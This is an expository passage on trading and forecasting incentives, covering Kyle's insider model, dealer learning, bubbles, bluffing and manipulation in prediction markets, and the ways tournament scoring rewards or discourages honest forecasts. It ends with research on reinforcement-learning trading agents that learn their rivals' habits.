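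### Knowledge and noise multiply

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out what private information is worth when some people trade for reasons unrelated to it. In his model, an insider knows what an asset will be worth, and noise traders buy or sell random amounts. A market maker sees only the total order, not who placed which part of it, and sets the price at which it expects to break even.

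Let the asset's value v have mean p₀ and standard deviation σv, and let the noise traders' net order u have mean zero and standard deviation σu. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other. The insider orders x units before learning u. If the market maker raises the price by λ for each unit ordered, the price is p₀ + λ(x + u), and the insider's expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx)x.

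This is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market maker, in turn, has to set λ so that the price equals the asset's average value given the total order. If the insider orders β units for every dollar of v − p₀, that requires

λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²).

Combining this with β = 1/(2λ) gives the equilibrium:

x = (σu/σv)(v − p₀),  λ = σv/(2σu),  expected profit = σuσv/2.

With σv = $10 and σu = 100 units, the insider orders 10 units for each dollar of mispricing, and each unit moves the price by 5 cents. If the asset is worth $10 more than expected, the insider buys 100 units. This raises the price by $5 on average and leaves a profit of $5 a unit, or $500 in total. The insider's average profit over all possible values is also $500. The noise traders lose that amount, and the market maker breaks even.

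If the noise doubles to 200 units, the insider trades twice as much at the same average price and earns $1,000. The price is just as accurate as before. In both cases, the insider's trading halves the variance of the pricing error, so the typical error falls from $10 to about $7.10.

Knowledge of the outcome and noise from other traders are each worthless without the other, and more of one makes the other more valuable. For an insider whose estimate has a correlation of r with the true value, the expected profit becomes rσuσv/2. An agent with a correlation of only 0.5 can therefore earn as much as a perfectly informed one by finding a market with twice the noise, so profits from different markets are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

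The insider also has to know how the market maker will respond. Suppose the insider knows that an asset is worth $10 more than expected, but believes that each unit it orders moves the price by 2.5 cents when the real figure is 5 cents. It would order 200 units instead of 100, push the price up by the full $10 on average, and earn nothing.

### What a trader can earn from noise alone

An extension of Kyle's model shows what knowledge of the other traders is worth by itself. Dana is a broker who knows nothing about the asset but handles the noise traders' orders, so she sees their net order, u, before the market maker sets the price. She knows that these orders carry no information and that the market maker will still move the price in their direction. If the noise traders buy, she sells at the inflated price. Her best response is to trade half as many units as they do, in the opposite direction.

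The market maker now faces half as much noise, so it learns more from each unit ordered and doubles λ to 10 cents. In the new equilibrium, Dana and the insider each earn $250, while the noise traders still lose $500.

| Market | Insider's profit | Dana's profit | Noise traders' loss | Typical price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, 100 units of noise | $500 | – | $500 | $7.10 |
| Insider, 200 units of noise | $1,000 | – | $1,000 | $7.10 |
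| Insider and Dana, 100 units of noise | $250 | $250 | $500 | $7.10 |
| Dana only, 100 units of noise | – | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |

Dana's ability to read orders is worth exactly as much here as perfect knowledge of the asset, but it has value only because someone else has that knowledge. Without an insider, the market maker would have no reason to raise the price when noise traders bought, so Dana could not sell at an inflated price.

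Kyle also considered many rounds of trading. The insider spreads out its orders so that its information reaches the price gradually. In the continuous version, the price reflects all of that information by the end of trading. A trader who only wants to make money therefore has a reason to hide what it knows for a while.

Noise traders may also be more predictable than Kyle assumed. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds trend followers, who buy after the price rises, and contrarians, who sell. The model has a single equilibrium, close to Kyle's, if these traders respond weakly to price. If they respond strongly, price movements can amplify themselves and the model may have several equilibria. In that case, even a perfectly informed insider would need to know which equilibrium the others were playing.

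In *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, Friedrich and Teichmann (2020) trained neural networks to play the insider and the market maker in Kyle's original game, and the networks converged on his equilibrium.

### Learning the outcome from other people's orders

A market maker can also forecast well just by studying its customers. Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) describes a dealer who posts a buying price and a selling price to customers who arrive one at a time. The dealer loses money to customers who know more than it does, and recovers these losses from everyone else through the gap between the two prices. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) summarizes the model as having a fraction ρ of informed traders and a dealer who expects to break even on every trade.

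Suppose the challenger starts with a 50% chance, 20% of customers know who will win, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the challenger is going to win, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If not, the probability is 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the challenger's chance to 60%, and a sale lowers it to 40%. The dealer can build this into its prices in advance by selling at 60 cents and buying at 40. After one purchase, the dealer's new prices are 69 and 50 cents. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the dealer puts the chance at 88%.

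These prices are calibrated even though the dealer has never looked at a poll, because it predicts the outcome by reading its rivals' trades. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the dealer's estimate tends to converge with that of the informed traders.

However, the dealer must be right about how many of its customers are informed. If it assumes that 20% are informed when none are, two random purchases raise its estimate to 69% while the true chance stays at 50%. Trade can also stop altogether. If too many customers are informed and the rest won't accept a wide gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices, the dealer cannot break even at any prices. It then has no orders to learn from, and the market stays closed until the information comes out some other way or the informed customers leave.

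### Selling before the outcome

So far, traders have held every position until the asset paid out. Traders who use order anticipation, such as buying before the outsider's excited fans do, profit by selling before the payout.

The challenger's contract costs 50 cents, and the challenger's true chance of winning is 50%. A poll due tomorrow will contain no real news, but Dana foresees that other traders will overreact and push the price to 60 cents. She buys today at 50, sells tomorrow at 60 and makes 10 cents. Her buyer pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average, and so has an expected loss of 10 cents.

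Carl knows that the chance is 50% but does not foresee the overreaction, so he has no reason to buy today. Tomorrow he can sell at 60 cents and wait for the count. Like Dana, he expects to make 10 cents, but he takes more risk, since he gains 60 cents if the challenger loses and loses 40 if the challenger wins. Dana's main risk is that the overreaction never comes. She also pays fees on two trades, which would take about 2 of her 10 cents at the Polymarket rate for politics quoted earlier.

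Carl's and Dana's sales both move the price back towards the true chance, but Dana's purchase the day before moves it away.

Gu and colleagues, whose "proper" bets appeared in the previous section, describe the same contrast formally. Their fundamental strategy places a new proper bet each time the forecast and price change, and holds them all to the outcome. Their momentum strategy keeps its total position equal to the current proper bet, so it buys or sells whenever the gap between its forecast and the price changes. In the simplest case, where the trader holds p − q contracts until the price moves from q to q′, the momentum profit before any price impact is

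(p − q)(q′ − q) = ½[(q − q′)² − (p − q′)² + (p − q)²].

This is the earlier profit identity with the next price in place of the true probability. The fundamental strategy needs an accurate forecast of the outcome, while the momentum strategy needs one of the next price.

To make money with this formula, Dana has to enter 60% as her "forecast", although she believes the chance is 50%. She then holds a tenth of a contract and earns 1 cent. If she entered 50%, she would hold and earn nothing. Her 60% is a worse forecast of the election than the original price, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.25. An agent that learns only from short-term profits may end up entering such numbers without intending to deceive anyone.

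Predicting the next price also gives a learning agent more feedback, though not necessarily more profit. Gu and colleagues point out that a trader can observe the next price but never the true probability. If a contract's price changes a hundred times before an election, the agent gets a hundred results to learn from, compared with one election result. Predicting the next price is the same as predicting the outcome only at the end, when the next "price" is the outcome itself.

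### Beauty contests

A trader who buys to resell has to predict what the next buyer will pay. If that buyer also plans to resell, the price depends on what they expect the following buyer to pay. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what other entrants will expect the average choice to be.

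Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2006 that such guessing can give public information too much weight in prices, even when every trader is rational. In a simple example, a contract pays 1 cent for each percentage point of the vote the challenger receives. The challenger will get 50%, but a public poll shows 54%. Each trader also has a private estimate that is as reliable as the poll, and these estimates average 50%.

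Traders who hold until the votes are counted give equal weight to the poll and their private estimates, so their valuations average 52 cents. Traders who plan to sell to them have to guess that average. They know that half of it comes from the poll, at 54 cents. The other half comes from private estimates they can't see, and each trader's best guess of those is its own forecast of the vote, which averages 52 cents. Their guesses therefore average ½ × 54 + ½ × 52 = 53 cents. Traders who plan to sell to this second group would guess 53.5 cents on average. Each extra resale halves the weight on private estimates and brings the price closer to the poll.

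Predicting other traders pays when a trader has to sell before the outcome is known. In an election market, traders who must sell before the count are right to give a poll more weight than its accuracy deserves, because their sale price depends on how other traders react to it. The resulting pricing error is an opportunity for a trader who knows the likely vote and can wait for the count.

### Riding a bubble

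Betting against a mispricing can lose money if the mispricing grows before it disappears. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modelled this in 2003 with rational traders who discover one after another that an asset is overpriced. None of them knows how many others have found out, and the price collapses only when enough of them sell. Each trader therefore has a reason to hold the asset for a while, even after learning that it is overpriced.

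The trader has to weigh one more day's gain against the risk of a collapse. Suppose an asset worth $50 trades at $60, and its price will rise by $2 a day until it collapses to $50. Holding it for another day pays if the chance of a collapse that day is below 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. At a price of $70, a collapse would cost $20 and the limit falls to 9%. The trader needs to know what the asset is worth to know how far the price could fall, but when it falls depends entirely on the other traders.

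Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds had behaved much like this during the technology-stock boom that ended in 2000. The funds held large amounts of technology stocks while prices rose and reduced their holdings of many of them before prices fell. This fits the theory, although holdings alone cannot prove that the managers thought the stocks were overpriced when they bought them. Betting against the boom was dangerous even for people who were right. Tiger Management, a large hedge fund firm that had mostly avoided technology stocks, lost many of its investors and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq index peaked.

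Prediction markets limit bubbles more because a contract pays at most $1 and usually has a known end date. A trader who expects to sell at an inflated price has to find a buyer before the result is known.

### When bluffing pays

Dana only predicted what others would do, but a trader can also try to mislead them. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, using the logarithmic automated market maker described earlier. A trader with only one chance to trade does best by moving the price to its honest belief. In their basic game, however, one trader goes both before and after a rival. If Ana is that trader and Ben is the rival, she could mislead him with her first trade and profit from his mistake with her second.

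Whether bluffing pays depends on how the two traders' information is related. In one case, Ana and Ben each test a product from the same batch to find out whether the batch is good. Given the batch's quality, their results are independent. With a 50% chance that the batch is good, tests that are right 80% of the time, and b = 100, an honest trader earns an average of $19 by going first and $13 by going second. Ben's result partly repeats Ana's, so whoever trades first gets the larger share. If Ana misled Ben, she would give up some of that advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium when information has this structure.

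In the other case, the traders' pieces of information are more useful together than separately. Suppose a contract pays out if two fair coins both land heads, and Ana sees one coin while Ben sees the other. An honest trader who goes first knows only one coin and earns $22, while one who goes second knows both and earns $35. Ana would therefore like Ben to reveal his coin before she reveals hers. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium in this case.

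Suppose Ana has tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. The price starts at 25 cents. If she trades honestly, she sells until the price is zero and earns $29. If she bluffs, she buys as though she had heads and raises the price to 50 cents, which costs her $41. If Ben also has tails, he moves the price to zero and she loses the $41. If he has heads, he raises the price further and she then sells until it is zero. If Ben fully trusted her, he would raise the price to a dollar, and under the logarithmic rule there is no limit to what he could lose.

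Chen and colleagues solve a simplified version in which Ana's first trade must be either honest or the trade she would make with heads. With fair coins, when she has tails, she bluffs a third of the time. Ben allows for this and raises the price only to 75 cents when he has heads. Ana's final sale then earns $139, but she can make it only half the time, so a bluff earns her $29 on average, the same as an honest trade. Ben still expects to gain $13 from his trade, because Ana really has heads in three out of four such cases.

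To bluff, Ana has to both know her own coin and predict how Ben will respond. An outsider who looks at the price after her first trade sees 50%, although she knows that the chance is zero, but the price is correct after her last trade.

Chen and colleagues prove that when trading has no fixed last round and traders hold information like the coins, no equilibrium reveals all of that information within a finite number of trades. Their remedy is to shrink the rewards for later trades, which makes waiting less attractive. The price then converges exponentially fast to the one that all the information together would justify, although traders may still bluff along the way.

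### Manipulators who pay other traders

Some people want to move a price for reasons outside the market. For example, a candidate's supporters might buy the candidate's contract to make a weak campaign look strong. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such a manipulator can make the price more accurate if other traders know one may be present. The manipulator acts as a noise trader, so other traders can profit by correcting the price.

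In Kyle's model, suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 100 units, and a manipulator adds an order that averages 80 units, also with a standard deviation of 100. The market maker knows the average and subtracts it, but the unpredictable part raises the standard deviation of total noise to 141 units and the insider's expected profit from $500 to $707. If the insider already knows the asset's value, the price is as accurate as before. But if learning the value costs $600, it would be worth paying for only when the manipulator is present, and the typical price error would then fall from $10 to $7.10.

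This reply depends on what the other traders know. If the market maker in the original example were unaware of the manipulator, the extra 80 units would raise the price by $4 on average. An insider who noticed would sell 40 more units and remove only half of the error, because correcting all of it would leave no profit. Additional informed traders would remove more, but they need money to trade with and a reason to watch the market, which a small market may not provide. Chen and colleagues describe the results of experiments and field studies on manipulating prediction markets as mixed, with some manipulators succeeding and other markets resisting manipulation well.

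## Does ranking forecasters against each other reward misreporting?

Entrants in a forecasting tournament can't sell before the outcome as traders can, but they can still try to gain by anticipating each other's forecasts. Whether this works depends on how the organiser turns scores into rewards. Under the same proper scoring rule, entrants often have a reason to misreport if only the best score wins a prize, but they have none if their rewards are their relative scores.

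### Paying the difference in scores

Suppose Ana puts the challenger's chance at 60% and expects Ben to report 90%. Each forecast's score is 1 minus its Brier score, so higher is better. By Ana's estimate, if she reports 60%, her expected score is 0.76 and Ben's is 0.67, which gives her a relative score (hers minus his) of 0.09. If she reports 91% instead, her expected score falls to 0.664 and her relative score to −0.006. Ana cannot affect the score subtracted from hers, just as a forecaster cannot affect the market's score in the Alpha Score, so reporting her true estimate is still optimal.

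Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed this kind of payment in 2004. In 2008 Nicolas Lambert and co-authors adapted it to wagers. Each participant stakes money and gets it back multiplied by 1 plus the difference between their own score and the stake-weighted average score. The payouts add up to the stakes, so the organiser risks nothing. The forecasting platform Metaculus builds its peer scores on the same principle, using logarithmic scores.

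*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that honesty stays optimal even if Ana suspects Ben knows more than she does. This depends on subtracting Ben's score from hers. Suppose the organiser instead multiplied Ana's score by Ben's report, and Ben already knew the result, so he reported 100% if the challenger won and 0% if not. Ana would be paid only if the challenger won, so she should report 100% whatever she believed.

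Relative scoring also assumes that entrants care only about their average reward. Ana's honest report earns her 0.45 if the challenger loses and -0.15 if the challenger wins. The gap between these results is twice the distance between her report and Ben's, so if she dislikes risk, she can reduce it by moving her report towards his. If the organiser pays out positive relative scores but does not collect negative ones, entrants have a reason to move away from their rivals instead. Against a rival at 50%, Ana would expect to receive 0.054 for honestly reporting 60% and 0.15 for reporting 100%.

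The argument also assumes that her report affects neither the outcome nor her rivals' reports. If rivals can see her report and respond, she may gain by misleading them, like the tournament entrant who publishes a false forecast and changes it just before the deadline.

Even when all these conditions hold, Ana can benefit from knowing her rivals if she can choose which questions to answer, because her relative score is highest where they are most wrong. She can therefore use an opponent model to choose questions, but it gives her no reason to report anything other than her belief.

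### Paying only the winner

Now suppose Ana and Ben compete for a single prize, which goes to the better score. If Ben reports 90% and Ana reports her true belief of 60%, she wins only if the challenger loses, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the challenger does, which she thinks has a 60% chance. Her belief determines only whether she should report above or below Ben's forecast, so her best report would be the same if she believed 51% or 99%.

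Ben can reason the same way and move above 91%. If both think the challenger will probably win, and a coin toss settles ties, they end up reporting 100%. Ana then wins the contest half the time, but would win only 40% of the time if she reported anything lower. A reader of these forecasts would learn that both entrants favour the challenger, but not that Ana considers the race fairly close.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. In Ana's case, moving from 60% to 91% lowers her expected score by 0.096 but raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worthwhile if she values winning at more than 0.48 on the same scale as her score. A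 reader who understands the incentive can correct for the exaggeration only if different beliefs still lead to different reports, so they couldn't recover Ana's 60% if everyone reported 100%.

Exaggeration can improve a crowd's average forecast. Lichtendahl and two co-authors showed in 2013 that, in a model where forecasters share some information and hold some privately, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. The average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for excessive caution and can use honest reports.

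At least one contest winner has described modelling rivals in this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, to predict an American college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what the other competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. There were 442 forecasters and 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams, but a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games. With so few results, luck was bound to affect who won, so it made sense to submit an entry that could benefit from it.

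### Why the most accurate forecaster often loses

Choosing the forecaster with the best score can also fail to select the most accurate one when everyone is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true chance is 50%. One forecaster says 50%, another 90% and a third 10%. The first is exactly right but cannot win, because one of the others always comes closer to the result.

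Adding events reduces the problem, but adding entrants makes it worse. The probabilist David Aldous called this a prediction tournament paradox, in which accurate forecasters tend to win one-on-one comparisons but the winner of a large tournament is often not among the most accurate.

Suppose a tournament has 100 events, each with a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A noisy forecaster says 40% or 60% at random and averages 0.26, but beats the perfect forecaster if more than 55 of those guesses fall on the right side, which happens about 14% of the time. With ten noisy rivals, at least one beats the perfect forecaster 77% of the time, and with a hundred it is almost certain.

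The noisy forecasters win because their scores vary more, and the prize goes to whoever is luckiest. An accurate forecaster can deliberately add the same kind of variation by exaggerating.

### When the favourite hedges

Aldous also wrote that honesty is best in the long run, and many organisers rely on this idea. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that honesty is not always best, no matter how many events there are. In their counterexample, a forecaster who is far better than the rest gains by hedging, which means moving its reports towards those of its rivals. Hedging lowers the favourite's average score but makes a bad score less likely.

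Suppose an expert forecasts 100 events, each with two possible results, and knows which result has a 60% chance each time. All the rivals report 50%. How often the expert finishes first depends on how much it hedges.

| Expert's report for the likelier result | Likelier results needed to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 56 of 100 | 82% |
| 55% | 53 of 100 | 94% |
| 51% | 51 of 100 | 97% |

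As in the contest between Ana and Ben, the expert does best by reporting something just on the right side of its rivals' forecasts.

The rivals here do not respond, but Monroe and colleagues also consider equilibria. In their model, an expert knows the true chances and the rivals know nothing. If the expert's knowledge is good enough and there are enough events, there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports nearly honestly. For example, suppose there are at least 32 events and the more likely result of each has a 90% chance. If the rivals report close to 50%, the expert does strictly better by reporting 70% than by staying close to 90%.

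The incentive to hedge can be very weak. With 32 events and rivals at 50%, the honest expert already wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging can add at most about 0.1 percentage points. An expert who cared even slightly about its score, or about giving useful forecasts, would probably stay honest. The incentive matters more when the favourite's lead is smaller, as in the table.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are evenly matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's scores, which roughly requires each to have between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. When many other events contribute to the result, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on any one event. Maximising the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximising the expected score, which a forecaster does by reporting honestly.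 The largest possible distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events.

However, adding events does not reliably produce these conditions. If one forecaster is slightly better, it becomes the clear favourite in a long enough contest. With more than two entrants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate again. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, because entrants who know they are far ahead or behind have the most reason to misreport.

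### Playing the leaderboard in the M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a financial contest that ran from March 2022 to February 2023 and tested forecasts and investment decisions together. Every four weeks, teams could update their forecasts for 100 stocks and funds, giving the probability that each one's return would fall in the top fifth, the next fifth and so on. They also chose a portfolio, which could include bets that a price would fall. The organisers ranked the forecasts by a proper scoring rule and the portfolios by return relative to risk, and divided $300,000 among the top-ranked teams. A third ranking, the duathlon, averaged each team's ranks in the other two.

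Forecasting skill and investment success were only weakly related. Of the 163 teams in the full-year ranking, 38 forecast better than a benchmark that gave every fifth a 20% chance, and 47 invested better than a portfolio split equally among all the assets. Only 11 did both, the number expected if the two were unrelated. Makridakis and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.099 between the two ranks, so one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

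Filip Staněk, an economist, won the duathlon by finishing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. The University of Nicosia lists the prize as $32,000. In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, Staněk (2024) explains that his forecasts were no help in choosing investments because they identified which assets were likely to move a lot, but not in which direction. An asset with a high chance of landing in the top fifth usually had a high chance of landing in the bottom fifth too.

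Staněk chose portfolios by looking at the leaderboard. Most teams bet mainly on rising prices, so a portfolio that did the same would tend to keep its rank, while one full of short positions could climb or fall quickly. Staněk bet on every asset to rise in the first four rounds and shorted ten of them in the next three. After slipping down the duathlon ranking, Staněk shorted all 100 in the eighth round to try to recover, not because of a belief that prices would fall. Prices happened to fall that month, and the ranking improved substantially. Staněk then bet on every asset to rise in the last four rounds to protect that rank.

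In a companion paper, *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) worked out how to choose the share of short positions to maximise the chance of first place, and simulated the result against 162 teams with random portfolios resembling those in the contest.

| Portfolio | Average investment score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Random, like the other teams' | 2.96 | 0.6% |
| Equal amounts of everything | 6.37 | 0.1% |
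| Skilled investor | 11.76 | 1.5% |
| Designed to finish first | −6.78 | 1.9% |

The portfolio designed to finish first had the worst average score but the best chance of winning. It was also far more likely than the others to finish near the bottom. Holding everything is sensible investment advice, but it almost never won because its results were too similar to everyone else's. When Staněk reran the simulation with the returns and portfolios from the actual competition, the chance of winning with the portfolio designed to finish first rose to 5.9%, probably because weak returns that year favoured short positions.

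The competition's results fit this account. Across the four quarters and the full year, 24 of the 25 top-five places went to teams that held fewer bets on rising prices than the median team. Such teams were also common at the bottom. Shorting for any reason would have separated them from the crowd, so this pattern does not show that they were playing strategically. Staněk also found no statistical evidence that any team was a better investor than another, and attributes the sixth place mostly to chance. Staněk estimates that strategic play could have raised the chance of a top-20 finish from 12% to at most 19%.

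### Contests that reward honesty

An organiser could avoid these problems by paying everyone according to their relative score, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. They also prove that a single-winner contest must use randomness to make honesty strictly best in every situation. Without randomness, a contest has only finitely many possible winners for each set of outcomes, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

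Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, each entrant wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of rivals).

These probabilities add up to 1, and an entrant maximises its chance of winning by maximising its relative score. If Ben reports 90%, Ana expects a 54.5% chance of winning if she reports 60% and a 49.7% chance if she reports 91%. Her attitude to risk no longer matters because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

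But a much worse forecaster can easily win. To reduce this risk, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains optimal if the events are independent and entrants treat them that way, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. This requires many events, because with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning each lottery.

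Frongillo and colleagues accept approximate honesty in exchange for needing fewer events. They give each entrant a chance of winning proportional to

e^(η × total score),

a formula known as multiplicative weights. When η is small, no single event changes an entrant's chances much, so the chance of winning again rises almost in a straight line with the score on each event. They prove that an entrant never has a reason to move a report more than 4η from its belief.

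Their formulas give the number of events that is enough to pick a good forecaster 95% of the time. A good forecaster is one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| How the contest picks a winner | Events, 100 entrants | Events, 1,000 entrants | Are entrants honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1,500 | 2,000 | Not necessarily, but these figures assume so |
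| A lottery for each event | 444,000 | 5.6 million | Yes, if events are independent |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0025 | 166,000 | 212,000 | To within one percentage point |

These are upper bounds, so smaller contests may work too. But the standard is already lenient, since a forecaster who was wrong by 30 points on every event could count as good even if another entrant was perfect. Multiplicative weights scale much better with the number of entrants, but in a contest of ordinary size they pick a winner almost at random. Over 100 events, an entrant who scored 0.1 better than a rival on each would be only 2.5% more likely to win than that rival.

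The same idea can be used in play-money markets, where a prize for the largest balance encourages reckless bets. Witkowski and colleagues note that if a lottery awards the prize instead, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to its balance, and no play money leaves the market, each trader does best by maximising its expected balance.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues write in *WOMAC* (2025) that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either the event lotteries or multiplicative weights, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. Their alternative, which has no lottery, scores each entrant against the average forecast of the other entrants who proved most accurate, rather than against the outcome. Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened. A forecaster who said 6% would get a terrible Brier score, but would do well against a group of good forecasters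 who averaged 4%.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, forecasters' WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their Brier scores on the rest better than ordinary Brier scores did. This is good evidence that the method reduces the role of luck. It doesn't show whether the method encourages honest forecasts, because the entrants did not know that anyone would score them this way.

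The theory has the same gap. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about entrants' information, honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities. A real organiser can only substitute other entrants' forecasts for those probabilities, and the proof does not cover that case. Suppose Ana has a private poll and correctly believes 60%, but knows that her best rivals' forecasts will average 80%. If the organiser scores her against that average, she will be penalised 0.04 for reporting 60% and nothing for reporting 80%.

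Srinivasan and colleagues argue that entrants are unlikely to play this guessing game, because outcomes determine which rivals count and those rivals should usually be accurate. This is reassuring for entrants who expect the best forecasters to know at least as much as they do, but Ana knows something the best forecasters don't, and the contest would reward her for leaving it out of her forecast.

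## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn when they trade against each other?

Landgraf and Staněk set out to model their rivals, but a reinforcement-learning agent has no such plan. It tries actions, receives a reward for each, and repeats those that earned high rewards. If the reward is profit, the agent learns to use anything in its observations that predicts profit, whether that is news about the outcome or a rival's habit.

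### What profit teaches

Several of the experiments below use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every trade, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + ρ · best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much later profits count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by acting at random, especially early in training.

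This formula does not reward a correct probability. Suppose an agent buys the challenger's contract before each debate and sells it the next morning. If excited fans always push the price up overnight, its estimate of the value of buying before debates will rise. A poll that predicts the winner but not the next morning's price would not affect its profit, so the agent would not learn to use the poll. If it had to hold its contracts until the votes are counted, the poll would become useful, but so would knowing that rivals overpay for outsiders.

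*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) gives unusually clean evidence that agents learn about their rivals. Its simulated agents trade a new asset every period, and the last asset's price has no bearing on the new one's value, so an agent trading alone could ignore it. But two agents that saw the last price learned to vary their orders with it, because it helped predict what the other would do. They earned about 10% more than competing traders would. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

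### Fixed rivals, copies and changing pools

What an agent learns about its rivals depends on which rivals it trains against. If those rivals never change, they are part of the environment, and training tends towards a best response to them. Such an agent can fail badly against new rivals, like a rock-paper-scissors player who has only faced people who play too much rock.

In self-play, the agent trains against a copy of itself that is also learning. Any habit the copy can exploit soon becomes unprofitable, which pushes both towards equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Julia Robinson proved a version of this in 1951: if each player keeps making the best response to the other's average past play, those averages converge to an equilibrium. The players' latest strategies may still cycle, for example from rock to paper to scissors.

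A third option is to train against a changing pool of rivals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, trained against earlier versions of itself and against agents trained only to find its weaknesses. An agent trained this way cannot rely on one rival's habits, but it may learn to recognise which kind of rival it faces and adapt to it. It is still unprepared for kinds of rivals that were never in the pool.

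The argument for self-play does not apply to most markets, even zero-sum ones, because they have more than two participants, so two learning agents can both gain at the expense of others.

Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, trained two agents that each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps. Each agent saw the time, the latest price and how many shares it had left, but nothing about the other agent. Every sale lowered the price for both, so each had a reason to sell before the other. In equilibrium, each would sell about 19 shares in the first step and 4 in the last. Both would do slightly better if they agreed to sell 10 shares in every step. By the paper's formulas, this would reduce each agent's cost from price impact from about $11.20 to about $11.00, on shares initially worth $1,000.

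When one agent always followed the equilibrium schedule, the other learned to follow it too, which was its best response. When both agents were learning, they usually settled on schedules other than the equilibrium one. In roughly half or more of the training runs, depending on how much the price moved at random, both had lower costs than in equilibrium. In most of the other runs, one agent sold quickly and had lower costs, while the slower one had higher costs.

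Lillo and Macrì suggest that the agents inferred each other's selling from the price. This is plausible because, even in their noisiest setting, random movements were typically about 1 cent a step, while the two agents moved the price by 2 cents when both sold at a steady pace. But the agents largely kept the schedules they had learned when the amount of noise changed after training. Much of their behaviour may therefore have been a habit suited to the rival they trained with rather than a response to what that rival was doing at the time. Lillo and Macrì did not test whether the agents punished each other for selling too fast, and they stop short of calling the result collusion.

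### The price of exploiting a rival

As in rock-paper-scissors, exploiting one rival leaves an agent open to others. The game of matching pennies illustrates how much the agent can lose. Ana and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ana wins $1 from Ben if the sides match and pays him $1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Suppose Ben shows heads 60% of the time.

| How often Ana shows heads | Average gain against Ben's habit | Average result against the worst possible rival |
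|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 75% | +$0.10 | −$0.50 |
| 100% | +$0.20 | −$1.00 |

The last column measures how exploitable Ana is. For every 10 cents she hopes to gain from Ben's habit, she risks losing 50 cents if he drops it or someone else takes his place.

Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise in 2007, the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its rival follows the observed habit with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 to a best response to the habit when p is 1.

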